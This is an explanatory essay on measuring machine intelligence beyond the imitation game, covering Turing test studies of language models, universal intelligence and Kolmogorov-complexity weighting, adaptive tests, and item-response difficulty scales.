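# Tests of machine intelligence beyond imitation, and whether humans can monitor them

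## What the imitation game measures and what a better test must do

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot do this reliably. In any test, the *examinee* is the system being tested, and the *examiner* is the person, program or other AI system that sets, runs or grades the test. An *item* is a single question, puzzle or environment within the test. Turing's judge is an examiner who makes up the items on the spot.

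### Turing's proposal

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. Turing argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He wanted to replace it with a closely related question that was much less ambiguous.

Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. A tries to make C get it wrong. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. The answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't identify the players by voice. Turing then puts a machine in A's place and asks whether C will be wrong as often as before. His standard thus compares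 two error rates, whereas the 50% threshold in recent experiments comes from comparing a machine directly with a person.

The typed channel separates intellectual from physical capacities. Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions and answers can also cover almost any subject. His examples include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet (the witness declines) and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that gave the correct answer at once would have been recognisable as a machine.

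Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, trace the idea back to Descartes, who held that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. Turing himself described a chess version in 1948, which Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) reconstruct in *Turing's First Imitation Game*. A rather poor player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of chess rules that a human operator works through by hand, and has to guess which. Turing reported having tried something like it.

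### Why a capable mind can fail and an empty one can pass

Turing raised the most serious objection himself. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would expose him. Similarly, a machine might fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Only a pass is informative, then, which was perhaps enough in 1950, when the dispute was over whether any machine could think at all. The game is little help to an examiner who wants to know how capable a machine is when it fails or when it far exceeds human ability.

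An *alien intelligence*, in the sense that matters here, is a capable system that differs from humans in its abilities, its goals or its concepts, and the game has trouble with each kind of difference. A system with alien abilities has to hide them, as the addition item illustrates. Alien goals are a problem because Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, so a system with no use for being mistaken for a man can lose without having been measured. A system with alien concepts, one that sorts the world into categories for which people have no words, would have to put everything into human terms before any of it counted in its favour. (Whether people could acquire such concepts is a separate question.)

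In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French described questions that would distinguish a machine from a person. The judge first polls ordinary people on questions such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People's ratings roughly agree, though few could explain theirs, because the ratings draw on many associations that people form unconsciously by living in a human body among other people. French called such questions subcognitive. A system without that past would produce a different pattern of ratings however intelligent it was, so French concluded that the game detects human intelligence, not intelligence in general.

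In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine's words in conversation do not settle what produced them. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a given length. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass a test of that length, but all its intelligence would be the programmers'. Such a table could never exist, because even if sense and grammar left only two options at each character, it would need about 10 to the power 301 entries to cover conversations of a thousand characters. Block's argument does not depend on building it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the same point using the vision scientist David Marr's terms: a system may match people in the problem it solves and still use quite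 different representations and processes to solve it.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed a partial reply in 2007, based on the size of the table. A table large enough for a long conversation would not fit inside the universe, so a machine that passes a long test must exploit regularities in language and the world. Passing is then some evidence about how the machine produces its answers. The reply is weaker for short conversations and undemanding judges, because simple tricks are more likely to succeed.

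French and Block both challenge the imitation game's *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to. French describes an examinee that has the ability but fails, and Block describes one that lacks it but passes.

Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that critics have misunderstood the test. On his reading, Turing asked whether a machine could *learn* to play the game, and the errors that make it look human would come from learning without special coaching. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing warned against educating a machine so that it grew into a form somebody had planned in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", nearly as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Gonçalves infers that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it to pass. That rules out ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated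 a psychotherapist with scripted prompts, and would also rule out Block's table.

The defence works against Block's objection, but the examiner can't confirm from a teleprinter conversation that a machine wasn't built to pass. That requires knowing how its makers built it. The defence also doesn't answer French's objection that a machine that had genuinely learned, but from a life unlike ours, would still fail. Today's language models don't fit neatly on either side of Gonçalves's distinction, because they learn from an enormous body of human text, much as Turing hoped, but experimenters then tell them to act human.

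### What recent imitation results measure

The outcome of the game depends on the judge as well as on the machine. Turing wrote in his 1948 report, in a passage Gonçalves quotes, that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the game a test of the observer's gullibility.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, provide figures for examining both contributions. Their two main studies, first released in 2025, used 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers from Prolific. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator spent five minutes talking to a person and a machine on a split screen, then said which was the person. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5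 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, which was included to check that interrogators could catch a weak opponent. Some runs gave the language model little more than background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. Others also gave it the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

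| Machine | Win rate, undergraduate judges | Win rate, Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups of judges, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, yet without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. If the win rate measured intelligence, adding a paragraph about slang to the prompt should not have doubled it. The judges matter too, since LLaMa with its persona won less than half its games against the students and nearly two thirds against the Prolific workers, although the prompts in the two studies also differed slightly.

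The conversations help explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Verdicts that cited a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, and one interrogator explained that the witness had not known something any AI should know. To win against such an interrogator, a language model has to feign ignorance, just as Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

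Judges still could not reliably tell machines from people in longer games. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, and report that three systems in all reached at least 50% when suitably prompted. The review *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that machines have now passed the test as Turing first conceived it, and treats the result as one piece of evidence among many.

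Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) studied imitation beyond conversation on a much larger scale in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents and showed them to 1,916 human and 10 AI judges in 72,191 tests. Three tasks involved language (captioning images, associating words and conversing) and three involved vision (naming an image's dominant colour, listing the objects in it and moving the eyes over it). In most tests, the judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

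*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier version of the paper, defines *imitation detectability* as the average of p(H|H), the share of human answers that judges call human, and p(M|M), the share of machine answers that they call machine. It is 1.0 when judges are always right and 0.5 when they do no better than guessing. For captions, human judges correctly labelled 67% of human answers and 46% of machine answers, which gives a detectability of about 0.57. Detectability was also 0.57 for conversation, and it was 0.53 for word association. A judge who labelled everything "human" would be right about 100% of human answers and 0% of machine answers, which also averages 0.5, so a score of 0.5 could mean either a perfect imitator or a useless judge. The team therefore included check questions with obvious answers, which the judges mostly got right.

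Simple AI judges did better than people. Most were support vector machines, standard classifiers that learn a boundary between two sets of examples. Here the examples were lists of numbers that a language model had computed from the text. On captions, such a judge recognised 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine answers without seeing the images. On word association, the AI judges beat people by a wide margin. This is relevant to French's argument because one-word associations closely resemble his rating games. The machine's associations still differed from a person's in ways a classifier could learn, but people could hardly see the difference.

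The comparison favors the classifiers, which had training that the human judges lacked. When Zhang and colleagues retrained them on only as many examples as people saw in a feedback experiment, people did better on captions, the classifier still did better on word association, and the two did about equally well on conversation. The conversation classifiers also did slightly worse than people on AI systems that had not been in their training data, though the classifiers judged single sentences while people read whole exchanges. Untrained AI judges can do badly. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine audio-capable models averaged 45% accuracy on spoken dialogues, against 73% for people, and several of them labelled almost everything human. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports a test in which seven chatbots identified three AI participants across 98 trials.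 AI judges have an advantage when they have labelled examples of the systems they will face, but there is little evidence that they have one in general.

Human and machine judges also respond to different things. Of the conversational systems, BlenderBot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Live questioning also changed the results. Judges who could question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo directly were right every time, but they made mistakes when the team substituted LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. How well a system imitated people barely predicted how well it did on conventional measures. For example, the captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on caption quality but passed for human less often.

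*Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which uses data from 3,824 human participants, separates *encoding*, the information in the answers that could reveal their source, from *readout*, the interrogator's use of that information. A third level, *meta-readout*, concerns whether interrogators have access to their own way of deciding. Human interrogators showed modest alignment in readout and comparatively more in meta-readout, while AI interrogators showed a complementary pattern. If this holds up, interrogators who are better at identifying the source may be worse at explaining their verdicts.

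### Machines that imitate and judge one another

In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) respond to the game's human bias by letting any agent that can send and receive messages fill the roles. In their Generalized Turing Test of A against B, a copy of B acts as judge. With probability 1/2, its unseen partner is another copy of B; otherwise, it is A, instructed to imitate B. Let p(A,B) be the probability that the judge identifies its partner correctly. A passes, written A ≥ B, if p(A,B) is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Turing's game corresponds roughly to the case in which B is a human.

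Ideally, this relation would be transitive for ranking agents, so that A ≥ B and B ≥ C give A ≥ C. But A might fail to imitate C even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, because B judges A by B's own questions, and C might ask others. A theorem bounds A's margin against C if B, when it acts as judge, asks its partner to imitate C with probability at least ζ and then judges the result much as C would. If A's margin against B is α and B's against C is β, A's margin against C is at most α/ζ + β plus two error terms for imperfections in the setup, so the guarantee weakens as ζ shrinks. In practice, with a tolerance of zero, the relation among nine language models was just under 60% transitive.

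Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore also used 2,160 games to compute each model's Turing Score, the average of its success as imitator and as judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.77, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.75 and GPT-5.4 with 0.73, while the small model Ministral 8B came last with 0.45. The order broadly follows the established leaderboards, although the game has no fixed questions and no answer key. This is evidence that skill at imitation can track general capability, which seems at odds with the weak link that Zhang and colleagues found. But the tests differ considerably, since an interactive contest in which strong models set the questions demands more than producing a caption that a passer-by takes for human.

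Even so, the results again mix the examinee's ability with the judge's. GPT-5.4 fooled other models in 91% of its games as imitator, but as judge it was right only 55% of the time. On average, then, its rivals came within five percentage points of being perfectly indistinguishable from it, in large part because it was a poor judge. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude's accuracy as judge rose from 40% with one turn of questioning to 90% with three or more. Ministral remained very poor at judging Gemini however many turns it had.

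The standard is still likeness, but to a different model instead of a human. If agent B asks for a password known only to copies of B, it will unmask any other agent, however capable. This is French's objection without the reference to humans. In a variant of the game, A may question a specimen of B beforehand. A single query was enough for Gemini to pass as Claude Opus in one set of these trials, but questioning the specimen sometimes made an imitation worse, possibly because the imitator produced a caricature. Of the ordinary and specimen games that contained classifiable questions, 88.5% included a question that probed style, identity or similar signatures, and only 7.2% relied on substantive questions alone. All nine models were built with technology from the same few years and learned largely from human writing, so their ranking cannot show how a mind with a different origin would do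 in the game.

### Two demands on a replacement

A replacement for the imitation game must be valid for a mind unlike ours. Its score must not depend on how closely the examinee resembles people or any other favoured agent, and its difficulty cannot simply be the rate at which people fail, since an addition that takes a person thirty seconds takes a computer almost no time. Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that call for common sense, went part of the way by scoring right and wrong answers instead of deception, but they still relied on human language and everyday human knowledge. A stricter test would define success and the relative difficulty of items without using human performance at all. It would also have to cope with all three kinds of alienness. An examinee with alien goals may leave an item unsolved because it has no reason to solve it, and its score will then look like a lack of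 ability.

People must also be able to understand the results. *Monitoring* means following a test's results and the examinee's conduct well enough to know what they show, which takes more than a correct score. The imitation game makes this easier because people ask the questions in their own language and can reread the transcript. Even so, some of Jones and Bergen's judges could explain their verdicts only by saying that they could "just tell". Machine judges are harder to monitor. Zhang and colleagues checked whether their classifiers relied on simple features such as word length, punctuation or the frequency of parts of speech, and found no feature or set of features that reliably separated people from machines across the tasks. Anyone can verify that the caption judge is right more often than a person by counting correct answers, but it is much harder to say what in the captions the judge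 relies on.

Human answers are a poor standard for an examinee very unlike a human, but they also let a person look at an item and the response and see whether the grade is fair. An examiner who stops using human answers has to give people another way to check the grades.

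## Scoring an agent across all computable environments

An examiner can test an agent without using human answers by placing it in a situation where some actions earn a reward and adding up what it earns. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases a general definition of intelligence on this approach. Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions from psychology and AI and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically, without referring to humans.

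### From agent to score

An *agent* is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, the agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.

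In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and switch to guessing 0 or 2.

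The test uses rewards instead of instructions, because requiring language would exclude many capable minds. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. Similarly, a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog different tricks without explaining them in words.

The next problem is how to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but this makes rewards beyond a certain horizon hardly count. Legg and Hutter instead admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The coin game would qualify only if its payoffs shrank from round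 to round. An agent's value V in an environment is then its expected total reward.

The definition covers every such environment that a computer can simulate. Environments can involve chance, as long as a computer can work out the probabilities. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests also rely on this principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits them equally well and gives 58 next.

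To measure simplicity, they used *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records of that length. The complexity of an environment is the complexity of a string that identifies it. The programs have to run on a particular computer, called the *reference machine*.

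Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its values over all environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Suppose there were only two environments, one with K = 2 and the other with K = 10. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one, so it scores 0.9/4, or 0.225. Agent B earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one, so it scores 0.5/4 + 1/1,024, or about 0.126. B's perfect result in the complex environment added less than 0.001 to its score. To overtake A, B would need full reward in 103 environments of complexity 10, with A earning nothing in any of them.

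This weighting ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine is useless in the others. A basic learner that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would outscore Deep Blue. It would still fail in an environment that rewards an agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, but an agent with a slightly longer memory would master that environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

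Legg and Hutter did not know how high humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they thought it possible that people would score no higher than some machine learning algorithms.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An extremely complex environment is very easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter would call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Their formula avoids relying on human performance, but it doesn't rank environments by difficulty.

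The measure also ignores how the agent produces its actions. When asked about Block's machine, which uses a table of stored conversations, Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care how it worked, because a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments has the power that matters. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, under a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, a long enough table of AIXI's first moves can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Mitropolsky and colleagues point out that machine intelligence still has no single accepted measure, and list universal intelligence alongside later proposals such as François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills.

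### Complexity, simplicity and reward

No program can compute K for every string. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of these may still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually print the string or run forever. The length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound on K, but examiners usually can't know how far that bound is from the true value.

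Legg and Hutter answered that they were offering a definition, and that a test need only approximate it. They compared the problem to defining randomness. No finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They also suggested computable substitutes for K, including Levin complexity, which takes running time into account. An earlier set of letter puzzles, the C-test, had already used Levin complexity.

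*Universal Intelligence* defends the preference for simple environments as a test of whether agents reason well, since an agent that expects simple explanations should do better on average when simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights determine which agent scores higher, as the example of A and B shows. Some preference is unavoidable, because weights with a finite sum over an infinite list of environments must eventually become tiny. The dispute is over which environments should get the most weight.

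Reward is harder to defend for an examinee with alien goals. The formula assumes that the examinee receives the reward signal, recognises it and pursues it, but an agent may well have other objectives. Legg and Hutter's argument that an intelligence without any objective would be unobservable and of no practical consequence doesn't cover this case. Even an agent that wanted the reward could score near zero if the signals reached it in a form it couldn't use.

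### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. By a standard theorem, changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, whatever the string, because any universal computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's score, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. If the complexities of the two environments in the example were swapped on another machine, A's score would fall to about 0.001 and B's would rise to about 0.25.

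Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can move an agent's score from almost 0 to almost 1. They considered an environment in which one choice of first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. With this machine, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. By choosing which action leads to the reward, an examiner could put any agent with a fixed first action, including AIXI, at either end of the scale.

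Another of their constructions favours a chosen policy. The environment behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives no more reward once the agent deviates. If this environment has enough weight, hardly any agent can do better than one that sticks to the policy. Any computable policy will work, so there is a reference machine on which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible.

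These machines are contrived, and one could require a simple, ordinary one instead. Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents. But it is hard to say what makes a machine ordinary. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation does not settle on a stable ranking. One could also require that the chosen machine and a standard machine be able to simulate each other with short programs, but someone would have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement may not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine rigged to favour one policy to within 0.001 can simulate the original with about ten extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends partly on how complicated the policy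 is, so a simple policy such as doing nothing adds little.

A universal intelligence score therefore means little unless the examiner publishes the reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes using large language models as reference machines, with prompts as the programs. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it does so by tying complexity to human language and culture, which the 2007 definition was meant to avoid.

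### Sampling environments and adapting the test

The formula suggests a practical test. If an examiner generates a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Short programs therefore appear more often in the proportion that the weights require, and the examiner only has to average the agent's rewards over a random sample. Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Every program that produces an environment contributes to that environment's weight, not only the shortest, so nobody has to compute K.

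Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with eight instructions that move along a tape, change its cells, read, write and loop. They added an instruction for randomness. In each cycle, the environment's program read the agent's recent actions and wrote a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which also removed most of those that would never stop. They used one random bit to determine whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

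Legg and Veness gave most agents 10,000 sampled programs per test. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order. From worst to best, they were a random agent, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking therefore depends on how long the agents have to learn. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation on the tape. But these were small changes to a single machine, and the two acknowledged that others would have to try different machines.

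Anyone can check an AIQ score by running the programs again, as the rewards involve no human judgment, but it is harder to understand what the agent had to do. Legg and Veness looked through some of the environments and reported that once programs reached about 30 symbols, many seemed "quite incomprehensible" to them. Sampling also gives only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's true complexity. An examiner can therefore be confident in an agent's average score without being able to say which abilities the agent used.

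A fixed random sample of environments is inefficient, because a strong agent spends much of its time on trivial ones and a weak agent on ones too hard for it. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an *anytime test* that adapts to the examinee. It starts with very simple environments at a very fast pace. The complexity of later environments depends on how well the examinee has done, and the pace slows if its results are poor. The score reflects the complexity and speed the examinee reaches. The examiner can stop the test at any point and get an estimate, which improves with more time. The test starts fast because it can then slow to a suitable pace in a limited time, whereas a test that started slowly enough for a plant might never finish.

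Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave complex environments more influence than Legg and Hutter had, and they were stricter about which environments to admit. An environment has to respond promptly, distinguish between agents, and be balanced, meaning that random behaviour earns zero on average. Hernández-Orallo designed a class of environments that excludes any in which the agent can get permanently stuck with good or bad rewards whatever it does next, including the one in which the first move decides everything. A single unlucky action can therefore no longer ruin a score, although the reference machine still influences which of the remaining environments come up.

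### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified prototype of this test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

Each exercise took place in a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through it in repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The examinee could see the whole network and moved from cell to cell collecting rewards, but had to work out which character was which. Each test had seven exercises, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350 moves. The team generated 20 tests and gave each to one person and to Q-learning,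 so each kind of examinee completed 140 exercises.

People and Q-learning did the same task, but it was presented to them differently. Q-learning received the contents of the cells as data. People saw coloured squares and abstract symbols, with an upward arrow in a green circle for a positive reward and a downward arrow in a red circle for a negative one. The team avoided marking Evil with a skull and crossbones because it would have given people information that Q-learning had to discover.

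| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward (possible range −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). The team estimated complexity by compressing the characters' movement patterns and measuring the length of the result. People and Q-learning both earned less when the patterns were harder to compress. This is modest evidence that a measure of complexity defined without human performance can help predict what people find hard. Within exercises of the same size, however, the relationship was statistically significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning and at only two for people.

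The trial favoured the program in several ways. The team had tuned the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in environments of the same general kind, while the people were new to the task. The program also started afresh with every exercise, whereas people could carry over habits that no longer applied. With only 20 participants, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

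Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the exercises were probably not general enough to capture the real difference between it and humans. Legg and Veness suspected that the patterns had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than humans. The prototype also left out much of the original proposal. It did not adapt to the examinee or take speed into account, and Good and Evil never reacted to the examinee's actions.

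These explanations are plausible, but the reasoning is circular. The test was meant to measure intelligence without taking humans as the standard, yet its designers judged it inadequate because humans did not come out ahead. Legg and Hutter had allowed for such a result. Deciding whether the test is faulty or the result is surprising but true requires evidence from outside the test, such as whether its scores predict performance on other tasks. Q-learning with a table would fail at most of what the participants did at work every day, which supports the designers' view, but those are human tasks, so relying on them makes humans the standard again. It was unclear what the score meant, even though a person could follow every move of every exercise.

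### One task, many interfaces

The trial did show, as its designers wanted, that very different examinees can take the same test through different interfaces. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) asked how far this idea can be extended, and described a universal test as a single abstract task with an unlimited number of possible interfaces. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any, but fairness alone does not make interfaces equivalent. The 2011 exercises can appear as lines of characters or as coloured squares. A computer can easily convert one into the other, but people would do much better with the squares.

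An examiner who chooses the wrong interface can miss a mind completely. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost entirely paralysed, and those around her thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Timing matters too. The chimpanzee Ayumu can note the positions of nine numerals after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, too short a time for many people to locate even one. Some biologists attribute a kind of cognition to plants, which respond far more slowly than animals. An examiner has to work out how long to show the information, how long to wait for an answer, and what level of detail the examinee can perceive.

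Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore defined the score of a universal test as the highest score the examinee would reach under any configuration of timing and resolution. The test has to search for the configuration that produces this score. After a poor result, it can try an easier task or a different configuration, and after a good one, it can keep the configuration and raise the difficulty.

They distinguished five levels of universality. At the first, the examiner knows the right timing and resolution, the channel through which the examinee communicates, what it finds rewarding, and which thing in the environment is the examinee. The examiner loses one of these pieces of knowledge at each further level, in that order, and has none at the fifth. An unfamiliar animal that will work for food may be at the third level, since the examiner can use food to discover how it communicates. At the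 fourth, the examiner would first have to infer the examinee's goals by watching its habits and what it resists. At the fifth, there may not be an obvious individual to test. A swarm may solve problems that none of its members can, so an examiner who tested the members one by one might miss its intelligence.

The score is a maximum over infinitely many configurations, and a better one may always remain untried, so what an examiner has measured so far is normally an underestimate. An examinee that scores high on a sound test has the ability, but one that scores low may only have been given the wrong interface. The same was true of Turing's game. Low scores are especially hard to interpret when the examinee has alien concepts, because the examiner has to think of a representation in which the task would make sense to it.

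A longer search reduces this error but can introduce the opposite one. An examinee that learns may become more capable during months of trial and error, so the final score partly measures what the examiner has taught it. Examiners can avoid this by resetting a program before each attempt, but they can't reset an animal or a person.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a test that could assess any possible mind in the physical world in a reasonable time is only a theoretical idea. They were more hopeful about restricted settings such as online games and social networks, where the examiner knows what signals an agent can send and receive even if nobody knows what kind of agent it is.

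## Problems whose difficulty is known before anyone solves them

Examiners usually find out how hard an item is by giving it to many examinees and counting the failures. This doesn't work for items that everybody fails, but an examiner needs such items to measure an examinee more capable than any person or existing machine.

### Difficulty as a failure rate

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, turns such counts into a scale. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each examinee an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

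P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An examinee whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the examinee's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below. A statistician estimates abilities and difficulties from a table of right and wrong answers by finding the values that make the table most probable.

Suppose every examinee has failed an item. If its difficulty were 3 units above the best examinee's ability, that examinee would have had about a 5% chance of solving it. At 5 units, the chance would have been 0.7%. Failure becomes more probable as the assumed difficulty rises, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. A statistician can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance which difficulties are plausible. But if the same examinees have all failed two items, both items get the same estimate,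 even if one is much harder than the other.

*Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a prominent index of this kind. The index applies the formula to whole benchmarks (fixed sets of items for comparing models) and adds a slope for each benchmark, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. A benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for a model gives little information about its capability, and the index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The index exists partly because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate the best models.

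A population of AI models changes every few months, which makes it a poor fixed point. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to use all of humanity instead. They took 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, and had a language model rate how much of each an item demands, from level 0 to level 5 and above, by following written rubrics. Each level was supposed to correspond to a success rate. If p is the share of the world's population that would solve an item, its level is

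L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten solves an item at level 1 and one in a hundred solves an item at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the team gave language models the results of existing tests, described who had taken them and asked the models to estimate the worldwide success rate. In one item from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, students use a formula for a man's step length to calculate his walking speed. Only 19% of the students solved it. The models had to adjust that figure to cover people of all ages, with and without schooling.

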